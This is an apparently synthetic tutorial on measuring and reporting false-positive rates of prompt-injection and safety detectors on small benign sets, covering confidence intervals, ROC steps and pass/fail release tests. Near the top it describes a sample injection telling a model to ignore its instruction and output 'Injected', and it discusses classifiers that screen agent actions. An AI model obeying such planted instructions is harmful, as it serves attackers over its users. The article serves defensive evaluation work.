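# Reporting false-positive rates measured on small sets of benign examples

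## What a false-positive rate on a benign set measures

The false-positive rate (FPR) of a detector is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Developers of AI systems use detectors to stop harmful requests before they reach a chatbot, to screen the web pages or emails an AI agent reads, and to check each command before the agent runs it. To find the FPR, a tester runs the detector on a collection of harmless inputs, called the benign set, and calculates the share it flags. The benign set often holds only a few dozen or a few hundred items, and the resulting percentage can mean several different things.

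### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Filters against prompt injection are one example. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the intended ones. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a developer instructs a model to summarise whatever passage follows. The passage is the Declaration of Independence, but somebody has added a line at the end telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output the word "Injected," which it does.

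A filter reads the input before the model does. It typically computes a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the input if the score is at or above a fixed threshold. Depending on the product, the system may then block the input, attach a warning or ask a person, but only the flag matters for measurement.

Four outcomes are possible. A flagged attack is a true positive, and an attack that passes is a false negative. A flagged benign input is a false positive, and a benign input that passes is a true negative. Two rates summarise them:

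$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all benign inputs}} \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all harmful inputs}}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is also called recall or sensitivity. Some authors report the false-negative rate instead, which is 1 − TPR.

Suppose a team tests a filter on 50 benign prompts and 60 attacks, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Rate |
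|---|---|---|---|
| 50 benign prompts | 2 false positives | 48 true negatives | FPR = 2/50 = 4% |
| 60 attacks | 45 true positives | 15 false negatives | TPR = 45/60 = 75% |

Each rate has its own denominator. The team could add a thousand attacks to the test and the 4% would not move, nor would it become any more reliable, because only benign prompts bear on it. Figures that mix the two rows behave differently. The filter made 17 errors on 110 inputs, an error rate of 15%, but that number depends on the team's choice of 50 and 60. So does the share of flags that were false, 2 of 47. This happens to be about 4% as well, which makes it easy to confuse with the FPR. Had the team run 500 benign prompts and seen the same 4% rate, there would have been 20 false positives among 65 flags, or 31%. (In real use this share depends on the base rate, the proportion of all inputs that are harmful.)

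The threshold ties the two rates together. Raising it can only remove flags, so FPR and TPR both fall or stay where they are. The pair that a given threshold produces is an operating point. Jacob and colleagues measured three of them for PromptGuard, an injection detector from Meta:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.91% | 22.82% |
| 0.999 | 1.80% | 17.02% |
| 0.99988 | 1.03% | 12.81% |

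An FPR is therefore not very informative without the TPR, because a filter that flags nothing has an FPR of zero. The TPR at a given FPR also depends on the data as much as on the detector. Meta's own evaluation of PromptGuard found a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1%, more than five times the TPR that Jacob and colleagues measured at nearly the same FPR on their benchmark.

### Who pays for a false positive

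When the filter sits in front of a chatbot, false positives harm the user. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) cites virtual assistants and medical diagnostic tools as settings where wrongly rejecting a request does real damage, because people need the answer at once. A block by the filter is also harder to get around than a refusal by the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) notes that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing the request, whereas an input blocked by the detector never reaches the model. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, which would also rule out the 4% filter in the running example.

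The same rate can cause more disruption for agents, because the detector can err many times in one task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs, the text that a tool such as an email search or bank lookup returns to an agent. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the outputs and would have blocked 69% of the tasks. If the 4% filter screened twelve outputs per task and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 39% of tasks (1 − 0.96¹²). Errors probably cluster in some tasks, which would lower that figure.

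How much a false positive disrupts an agent's work depends on what the system does after the flag. In *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents under attack, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aborted the agent whenever the same ProtectAI detector flagged a tool output. The detector's false positives badly reduced the number of tasks the agent finished. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a less disruptive setup for the company's coding agent. A classifier checks the agent's actions and returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason, so a false positive usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

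False positives also burden the person who reviews the alarms. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve commands one by one, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. A detector that sends a reviewer many false alarms risks the same effect, which would lead the reviewer to overlook some correct alarms.

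### Three readings of the 4%

In the narrowest reading, "FPR 4%" means that this version of the filter, at this threshold, flagged 2 of these 50 prompts. If the filter always gives the same score to the same input, a rerun will flag the same two. This reading requires little more than correct labels and a record of the version and threshold. The count is still useful because a developer can look at the two prompts to see what went wrong, or run next month's version on the same 50 to check for changes.

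More often, readers take the 4% as an estimate for all prompts of this kind, including those not in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for tests of language models. It calls performance on the fixed questions of a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for the choice of questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. The same holds for detectors, since another 50 prompts of the same kind might have produced no flags, or four.

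To move from the count to this wider rate, the team has to define "this kind" and give some reason to treat the 50 prompts as a fair sample of it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is hard. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to gut a fish or build a weapon in Minecraft, with 25 questions for each of ten types. It tests whether chat models refuse such questions, but a wrongful refusal counts in the same way as a wrongful flag. The 2023 version of GPT-4 fully refused 16 of them (6.4%), and 13 of those 16 were of a single type, questions about the private details of fictional characters. Without that type, the rate is 3 in 225, or 1.3%. If the test had twice as many questions of that type, and GPT-4 refused them at the same rate, the overall figure would be 10.5%. Nothing outside the test makes 25 per type the right proportion, so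 the 6.4% depends on the test's mix of questions as well as on the model. This is not a fault in XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues present as a small diagnostic suite, but it makes the breakdown by type more informative than the total.

The strongest reading is that the filter will flag 4% of harmless inputs in real use. That requires the benign set to resemble real traffic, because a detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between kinds of harmless text, so the reported rate depends on which kind the tester uses. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2, with its threshold unchanged, flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of business emails, 30.1% of tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents.

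Many benign sets are not meant to resemble traffic, because they consist of items chosen or written to look like attacks. Shire and Kim state that the rates on their set of this kind do not estimate FPR in deployment. Anthropic ran its action classifier on 10,000 real tool calls and found an FPR of 0.4%, which comes much closer to such an estimate. But the calls came from Anthropic's own employees, so applying the figure to customers who work differently would require further argument.

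### Why benign sets are small

Ordinary harmless text is easy to collect. Liu took 7,504 chunks of it from public collections of web pages, emails and software documentation, and treated every chunk as benign because of where it came from. Benign examples that look like attacks, and those that only an agent at work produces, are harder to collect.

Someone has to write each benign item that looks like an attack, and someone has to check that it is harmless. Li and Liu built their set, NotInject, around trigger words such as "ignore" that are common in injections. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts, had three people with security expertise rate the candidate words, and used a language model to write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The model then rechecked the sentences for hidden injections, and they were all reviewed manually.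 This process produced 339 prompts. Shire and Kim's set is larger, but their label audit covered a sample of 200 items, of which the first author judged 3 not clearly benign.

Judging the results can take as much work as writing the items. Röttger and colleagues judged refusals by hand, with two annotations per response. They tested five model set-ups on 450 prompts (250 safe ones and 200 unsafe contrasts), which required 4,500 judgements. Testers don't need this step for a detector that returns only yes or no.

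The size of a benign set for agents is limited by the supply of tasks and the time to run them. Debenedetti and colleagues designed the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by hand, and some need a chain of up to 18 tool calls. Running them all takes many model calls for every agent under test, and limited access to Claude 3 Opus kept the team from analyzing it in depth. To reduce the running time, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo provides for each task, with no model or attacker involved, and recorded what the tools returned. This is fast and the outputs are certain to be benign, but their number is still limited by the 97 tasks.

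These are the sizes of five sets that researchers use or have recently built:

| Benign set | Benign items | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, benign part | 100 | each on the same topic as one of 100 harmful requests |
| XSTest, safe part | 250 | ten types of 25, written by hand |
| NotInject | 339 | three subsets of 113, by number of trigger words |
| AgentDojo tool outputs, as replayed by Liu | 339 | from 97 tasks in four simulated settings |
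| PIDS-Bench, hard-benign part | 1,472 | 872 from public collections, 600 written for the purpose |

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) paired each benign request in *JailbreakBench* with a harmful one. For example, they paired a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations with a request to plan a fake charity. They acknowledge that some of the 100 benign requests are borderline and that providers might disagree about whether a model should refuse them, so even the number of benign items is open to some dispute.

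A set's total size can also somewhat overstate how many examples are behind a reported rate, because papers often report results by subset. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives the NotInject results of several safety classifiers separately for prompts with one, two and three trigger words. Each subset has 113 prompts, so one flagged prompt adds 0.88 percentage points to the FPR. Granite's FPR rises from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, which is an increase from 2 flagged prompts to 12. The paper also describes WildGuard as growing more defensive as the number of trigger words increases. WildGuard's rates are 0.88%, 0.88% and 2.65%, which correspond to 1, 1 and 3 flagged prompts.

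## How the number of items limits the rates that can be observed

A detector either flags an item or doesn't, so a test on n benign items can only give an FPR of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. The step of 1/n is the granularity of the measurement.

| Benign items (n) | Step in the FPR | Flags allowed by "FPR of at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 0 |
| 50 | 2 points | 0 |
| 100 | 1 point | 1 |
| 250 | 0.4 points | 2 |
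| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 100 |

An FPR measured on 50 items moves in steps of 2 points, so no result lies between 0% and 2%. The filter in the running example flagged 2 of 50 prompts, or 4%, and the nearest possible results are 2% and 6%. If the next version flags one fewer prompt, the FPR falls to 2%, and the team could truthfully report that it has halved the rate. The TPR also moves in steps, of about 1.7 points on 60 attacks. Catching 46 attacks instead of 45 would raise it from 75% to 76.7%.

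A small step between observable rates, 1/n for n items, does not by itself make a rate accurate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) recalculates error rates from published papers on network intrusion detectors and treats 1/n as a counting increment, not a confidence limit. The choice of items adds a separate uncertainty, which on small sets usually spans several steps.

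### A target rate as a pass/fail test

Suppose a team tests a filter on 50 benign prompts and will release it only if the observed FPR is at most 1%. One flag would make the FPR 2%, so the filter passes only if it flags nothing. A target of 0.1% or 1.9% would have the same effect.

How often would a filter pass? Let p be its true FPR, meaning the share it would flag among all prompts of the kind the team sampled, and assume that the prompts are independent random draws. The filter leaves any one prompt unflagged with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it leaves all n unflagged is

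$$P(\text{no flags}) = (1-p)^n$$

For 50 prompts this gives:

| True FPR | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

A filter whose true rate is exactly 1% meets the requirement but still fails the test 39% of the time, while a filter with a true rate of 2%, twice the permitted rate, passes more than a third of the time. The test is fairly good at stopping filters with a true rate of 5% or 10%, but it can't separate filters just below 1% from those just above, although its wording implies that it can. It is also stricter than it looks, because a developer needs a filter with a true rate of about 0.1% to be 95% sure of passing.

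Factories have long used tests like this to accept or reject batches of goods. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes each test by two numbers, (n, c). The inspector examines n items and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. The operating characteristic (OC) curve shows the chance of acceptance for each true defect rate. In this notation, the team's requirement is a (50, 0) plan, and the table above lists five points on its curve.

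The team could relax the requirement to one flag, a (50, 1) plan. A filter with a true rate of 1% would then pass 91% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5% would pass 28% of the time instead of 8%. Changing c only trades one kind of mistake for the other, and reducing both takes more items. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 10 flags, a filter at 2% passes only about 1% of the time. (A filter at exactly 1% still fails about 42% of the time, since it sits right on the limit.)

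Because c must be a whole number, a small change in the size of the set can change how strict a percentage target is. One flag in 99 prompts is 1.01%, which exceeds a 1% limit, while one flag in 100 prompts is exactly 1% and meets it. A filter with a true rate of 1% therefore passes 37% of the time on 99 prompts and 74% of the time on 100, even though the extra prompt adds almost no information.

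A release criterion should state the number of items and the number of flags allowed, for example "no more than 2 flags on these 250 prompts". Before running the test, the team can calculate the chance of passing at an acceptable false-positive rate and at an unacceptable one. If the two chances are close, the test will not reliably distinguish between those rates.

### Why the curve of TPR against FPR is a staircase

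Researchers often show a detector's performance at every threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. On a test set, the curve starts at a threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the curve in the running example goes up by 1/60 each time the threshold reaches an attack's score and right by 1/50 each time it reaches a benign prompt's score.

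The empirical ROC curve is a staircase. Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, note that its jumps can occur only at false-positive rates that are multiples of one over the number of benign items, and that the height of each jump is a multiple of one over the number of harmful items. They also note that the curve's shape depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every attack 0.9 and every benign prompt 0.1 has the same curve as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.50.

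In an invented example that shows the steps, the filter's threshold is 0.80 and its three highest-scoring benign prompts score 0.96, 0.88 and 0.71. Of the 60 attacks, 27 score above 0.96, 39 above 0.88 and 52 above 0.71.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.96 | 0/50 = 0% | 27/60 = 45% |
| just above 0.88 | 1/50 = 2% | 39/60 = 65% |
| 0.80 | 2/50 = 4% | 45/60 = 75% |
| just above 0.71 | 2/50 = 4% | 52/60 = 87% |

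Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to just above 0.71 catches seven more attacks and adds no false positives on this set, because none of the 50 benign prompts scores in that range. Other benign prompts might, which is one reason for caution when choosing a threshold from such a table.

People often compare detectors by their TPR at an FPR of 1%, but no threshold gives that FPR on this set. The best TPR with an FPR of no more than 1% is 45%, the same as the TPR at 0%. A single benign prompt, which scores 0.96, determines this figure. Without that prompt, the TPR would be 65%.

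It is tempting to draw a straight line from the point (0%, 45%) to the point (2%, 65%) and read off 55% at an FPR of 1%. This line has a real meaning, but a different one from what most readers would assume. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) considers a detector that uses one rule with probability q and a second rule otherwise. Its rates are the weighted averages of the two:

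$$\text{FPR} = q\,\text{FPR}_1 + (1-q)\,\text{FPR}_2 \qquad \text{TPR} = q\,\text{TPR}_1 + (1-q)\,\text{TPR}_2$$

With q = ½, this gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 55%. To obtain those rates, the filter would have to choose between the higher and lower thresholds at random for each input, with equal probability. The choice affects only inputs that score above 0.88 but no higher than 0.96, which the filter would flag half of the time. Any single run on the 50 prompts would still flag either none or one, so the 1% is an average over many runs.

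Such coin flips are useful in statistical theory. Hajek and Kang include one in their definition of the best possible detector, where it decides the cases that fall exactly on the threshold. In a product, a coin flip would be awkward because the same harmless email might pass once and fail the next time, and an attacker whose prompt scored 0.92 could send it again. A team that plans to run one fixed threshold should report points that a fixed threshold can produce.

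With only 50 benign prompts, the observed FPR can't fall between 0% and 2%, though the detector's true FPR may. For example, a threshold of 0.92 may well have a true FPR close to 1%. The team can't see this because no benign prompt in the test set scores between 0.88 and 0.96, so every threshold in that range gives the same observed rate. With 1,000 prompts, the observed rate would change in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 2, and some threshold would probably show a rate very near 1%.

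### Tied scores

Sometimes the detector causes a gap between the false-positive rates that can be observed. If it gives several benign items the same score, any threshold flags all of them or none, so the rate jumps by the whole group's share of the benign set.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, reports a case from credit-card fraud detection, where the benign items are honest transactions. There are 59,706 of them, so the step of 1/n is only 0.0017%. But 24 transactions share the highest score. A threshold above that score flags none of them, and a threshold at that score flags all 24, so the FPR jumps from 0 to 24/59,706, or 0.0402%. An operator who wants an FPR of 0.01% on these transactions, about 6 flags, can't have it. (Berlin's results also list an FPR of 0.0100% on the same 59,706 transactions, which a tie of 24 at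 the top would rule out. The two figures cannot both describe the same scores.)

Ties often come from the way a detector computes its score. Many detectors map an unbounded internal value to the range from 0 to 1, and extreme inputs can all end up at almost exactly 1. Berlin found that the scores from boosted trees saturated at an FPR of around 0.1% on the fraud data, and used a simpler linear model for the evaluation because its scores stayed distinct further into the extreme range. A language model that rates each input from 1 to 10 produces even coarser scores, with at most ten thresholds that flag anything. A detector that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single operating point. Shire and Kim did not compute the area under the ROC curve for PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B because they had no continuous scores from these two detectors.

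*On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) points out that, with discrete scores like these, the possible operating points are separate dots, not a curve. Plotting software usually joins the dots with lines. If an attack and a benign item share a score, the plot moves up and right at the same time, so the joining line is diagonal, as *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* (2025) describes. A threshold can produce only the rates at the two ends of that diagonal, not those in between.

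More test items shrink the step of 1/n but don't break these ties. If about 0.04% of honest transactions receive the top score, doubling the set would give roughly 48 tied items out of 119,412 and the same jump in the false-positive rate. The operator needs finer scores, such as the detector's internal value before it is compressed to between 0 and 1.

### Smaller groups have larger steps

When testers report results by category, the FPR moves in larger steps because each category has fewer items, as with the three NotInject subsets. The 600 prompts that Shire and Kim wrote for their hard-benign set fall into eight families of 75, such as security education, guardrail design and fiction. One extra flag raises the FPR by 0.17 points on the full set but by 1.3 points within a family, so a family's FPR can be 0% or 1.3% but nothing in between.

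The prompts Shire and Kim took from public collections divide less evenly. The group from Dolly-15K has only 18 prompts, so each prompt changes the group's rate by 5.6 percentage points. The group from OpenAssistant has 40, so each prompt changes the rate by 2.5 points. A difference of 5 points between two such groups may come from a single prompt. Shire and Kim keep the smallest groups in their released analysis but draw no conclusions from them, which seems right.

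An FPR limit is harder to meet when it applies to each small group separately. Suppose that a detector has a true FPR of exactly 1% in all eight families of 75 prompts. A limit of 1% on the whole set of 600 allows 6 flags, and the detector passes about 61% of the time. A team might instead apply the 1% limit to every family, to guard against a weak spot in one of them. This allows no flags on any of the 600 prompts, because one flag in 75 is already 1.3%. The detector's chance of passing falls to 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, and even a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would fail 45% of the time.

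A breakdown by category can still help a developer find problems, as it did for GPT-4 on XSTest, because a large cluster of errors in one category is noticeable however much a single item changes the rate.

### Decimals and counts

Two flags in 50 items is a rate of 4%, and the nearest other possible rates are 2% and 6%. Writing it as 4.00% adds no information and suggests that the tester could have told 4.00% from 4.01%. One detector that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined has an FPR of 0.452%, based on 2 flags among 442 benign items. One flag fewer would have given 0.226%, and one more 0.679%, so the three decimal places overstate the precision of the test.

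Rounding too much can also lose information, especially on larger sets. An FPR of 15% on Shire and Kim's 1,472 hard-benign prompts could mean any number of flags from 214 to 228. Their figure for PromptGuard 2, 0.1515, corresponds only to 223 flags. The extra decimals are justified here, but giving the count is more direct. Shire and Kim do this for their simple keyword filter, reporting 337 of 1,472, or 0.229.

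A percentage that matches no whole number of items usually has an explanation. For example, Shire and Kim report an FPR of 4.7% for one detector on the 68 Dolly-15K prompts, where 3 flags would be 4.4% and 4 flags 5.9%. The 4.7% is an average over five training runs, and an average can fall between the rates possible in a single run.

A manual on reporting medical statistics from the American College of Physicians tells authors always to give the numerator and denominator with a percentage, because "20% of patients" can describe 1 patient out of 5. Similarly, "an FPR of 4%" can describe 1 false positive out of 25 benign examples, 2 out of 50 or 400 out of 10,000, which a reader would rightly treat very differently.

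When a paper reports rates without counts, later readers may be unable to recover the counts. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues judged 21 of 25 papers on intrusion detection eligible, but could reconstruct operating points from only five. One of those five gave only rounded proportions. Its best detectors had an FPR of 2%, which could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and nobody can calculate a confidence interval because the paper did not state how many benign items it used. In another paper, the figures for attacks did not add up to the stated total, but the benign row was complete, with 12 false positives in 6,000, so the FPR of 0.2% was still recoverable. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues conclude that no new statistical method is needed, and that publishing the counts and the origin of the data beside the rates would often be enough. For the running example, that means writing "2 of 50 benign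 prompts (4%) and 45 of 60 attacks (75%)".

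## Confidence intervals for false-positive and true-positive rates

In the running example, 2 flags on 50 benign prompts are compatible with a range of true rates. A confidence interval gives such a range. Statisticians have proposed dozens of ways to compute one, but the most familiar works badly on a small set with few flags.

### The binomial model

As before, p is the filter's true FPR on prompts of the kind the team sampled. If X is the number of flags on n prompts, the binomial model gives the probability of each possible count:

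$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

The model requires independent random draws, and the team must have fixed n and the threshold before looking at the results. A filter that always gives the same prompt the same score still fits the model, because the randomness comes from the choice of prompts. Sets with many near-duplicates violate independence, and the true uncertainty is then usually larger than the formulas below give.

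If the true rate p is 4%, a test on 50 prompts has a 13% chance of producing no flags, a 28% chance of producing exactly two and a 14% chance of producing four or more. A confidence interval uses the observed count to estimate a range for the true rate. A 95% interval is calculated by a method designed to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

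Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true rate p. It depends on both p and the number of examples n, so a method labelled 95% may have 99% coverage at one true rate and 60% at another. No ordinary method can achieve exactly 95% coverage at every p, because the number of possible intervals is limited. A test on 50 prompts has only 51 possible counts and so only 51 possible intervals, and coverage jumps whenever p crosses an endpoint of one of them.

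### Four methods applied to 2 of 50

The observed rate, written p̂ = X/n, varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). On large sets it roughly follows a normal distribution, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. The true p is unknown, and the Wald interval, which most introductory courses teach, simply puts p̂ in its place:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%$$

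For 2 of 50, the estimated standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points and the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, even though a rate can't be negative. Software often cuts the interval off at zero, which removes the negative values but doesn't change the upper end.

The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but keeps the unknown p in the standard deviation. It contains every p for which the observed rate is no more than z standard deviations away:

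$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its solution is

$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 2 false positives in 50 benign examples, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.5%. The observed 4% is closer to the lower end because, at these rates, a higher true FPR makes observed rates vary more. If the true FPR were 13.5%, observed rates would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 4% would be 1.96 standard deviations below the true rate. If the true FPR were 1.1%, the standard deviation would be only 1.5 points, and 4% would be 1.96 standard deviations above the true rate. The Wald method uses a standard deviation of 2.8 points in both directions, which is too small above 4% and too large below it.

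The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of just 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one would:

$$P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025$$

In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) gives the solutions to these equations as quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). For 2 of 50, the limits are 0.5% and 13.7%.

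A Bayesian interval begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before the test. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the distribution after the test is

$$\text{Beta}(x + a,\; n - x + b)$$

and the interval runs from its 2.5% to its 97.5% quantile. The uniform prior, a = b = 1, treats every rate as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1. The result has the meaning that many people wrongly give to a confidence interval: given the prior, the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. Statisticians nevertheless often judge these intervals by their coverage too.

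| Method | 95% interval for 2 of 50 |
|---|---|
| Wald | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.8% to 12.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 13.5% |

All the methods except Wald give an upper limit of about three times the observed FPR of 4%. Their lower limits differ more, so the choice of method can determine whether a true FPR of 1% falls inside the interval. The Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals include 1%, while Wilson's just excludes it. Under the binomial model, a filter with a true FPR of 1% flags two or more of 50 prompts in 8.9% of tests. That is too often to rule out 1% at the 2.5% level, so Wilson's lower limit is a little too high here.

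### A separate interval for the true-positive rate

The filter caught 45 of 60 attacks. The interval for its TPR is 63% to 84% with Wilson, 62% to 85% with Clopper–Pearson, and 64% to 86% even with Wald. The methods agree better here because the numbers of caught and missed attacks, 45 and 15, are both reasonably large.

The TPR needs its own interval because it is calculated only from the attacks, just as the FPR is calculated only from the benign prompts. Medical researchers follow the same rule for diagnostic tests. *Sample size determination for point-of-care COVID-19 diagnostic tests*, for example, bases the interval for sensitivity on the number of patients with the disease.

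A single study can estimate the true-positive rate much less precisely than the false-positive rate. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts of agents at work and flag faults in the benchmark. One scanner, which looked for broken tools, caught 74% of the faulty transcripts (interval 42% to 100%) and passed 89% of the sound ones (interval 88% to 90%). The first interval is wider because there were few faulty transcripts. Mohl and colleagues estimate that about 100 confirmed faults would give a usable estimate of the true-positive rate, with a lower bound near 78% if the true value is 85%. If one transcript in ten were faulty, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 faulty ones.

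If the benign prompts and the attacks are independent samples and each 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing its true rate, the chance that both do is only about 90% (0.95²). Two 97.5% intervals give about 95% for the pair. With Wilson's formula and z = 2.24, these run from 0.9% to 15.5% for the FPR and from 61% to 85% for the TPR.

### Why low rates are the difficult case

Suppose a filter has a true FPR of 1% and a team tests it on 100 benign items. The filter flags none of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0% and excludes the true rate. Almost every other likely count gives an interval that contains 1%, so the "95%" interval has a coverage of about 63%.

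On 50 items the problem is worse. These are the exact coverages of three nominal 95% methods, calculated from the binomial model:

| True FPR | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 97% | 97% |

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. When the true FPR is low, Wald intervals mostly miss by lying entirely below it, which makes the filter look better than it is. Wilson intervals miss in the other direction. With 50 items, the Wilson interval for zero flags extends up to 7.1%, and the intervals for higher counts have higher upper limits. If the true FPR is below 7.1%, a Wilson interval can therefore miss only by lying entirely above it, which makes the filter look worse than it is.

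This also explains a well-known dip in the Wilson interval's coverage. If a filter flags one of 100 benign items, the interval starts at just under 0.18%. If the true rate is slightly lower than that, the interval contains it only when the filter flags nothing, which happens about 84% of the time. In the other 16% of tests, the interval overstates the FPR. This is a real failure of coverage, but a mild one for readers mainly worried about approving a filter that flags too much.

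Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) gave the standard account of these problems in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. They showed that the Wald interval can fail on large samples too, and that adding data can make it worse. With a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop occurs because the interval for exactly one flag ends just above 0.5% at 591 items but just below it at 592, where it excludes the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and drops again, to 85.2%, at 954.

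Textbooks usually warn against the Wald interval on small samples and offer a rule for when it is safe. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from eleven popular texts. A common one requires np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5, or 10 in stricter versions. Nobody can check this, because p is unknown. Even when the condition holds, the worst-case coverage on large samples is no better than 87.5% with the limit of 5 and 92.6% with the limit of 10. Some texts use the observed rate instead of p, which makes the rule easy to check. Brown and colleagues reject this version too, because coverage concerns all the samples a test might produce, and a rule based on one sample can't guarantee it.

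For samples of up to 40 they recommend the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. For larger ones they find these two and the Agresti–Coull interval comparable, and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to present. It adds z²/2 flags and z²/2 unflagged items to the data, roughly two of each, and then applies the Wald formula:

$$\tilde p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n+z^2}}, \qquad \tilde p = \frac{X + z^2/2}{n+z^2}$$

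For 2 of 50, the Agresti–Coull interval is 0.3% to 14.2%, noticeably wider than Wilson's even though n is above 40. The recommendation is based on overall performance, and the methods still differ for rates near zero. In a comment published with the paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who proposed the method, prefer Wilson's interval for statistical practice and their own for elementary teaching. Wilson's seems the better choice for false-positive rates, since with software it doesn't matter which formula is simpler.

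Brown and colleagues also propose reducing the dip in the Wilson interval's coverage by replacing the lower limit when the count is very small. With two flags, the new lower limit is 0.355/n, or 0.7% for 50 items. The modified interval for the running example is 0.7% to 13.5%, which includes the 1% that the ordinary Wilson interval wrongly excluded.

### Simulations of small language-model benchmarks

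In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the same methods for AI evaluation. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval. The researchers simulated the share of questions a model answers correctly, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of prompts a filter flags.

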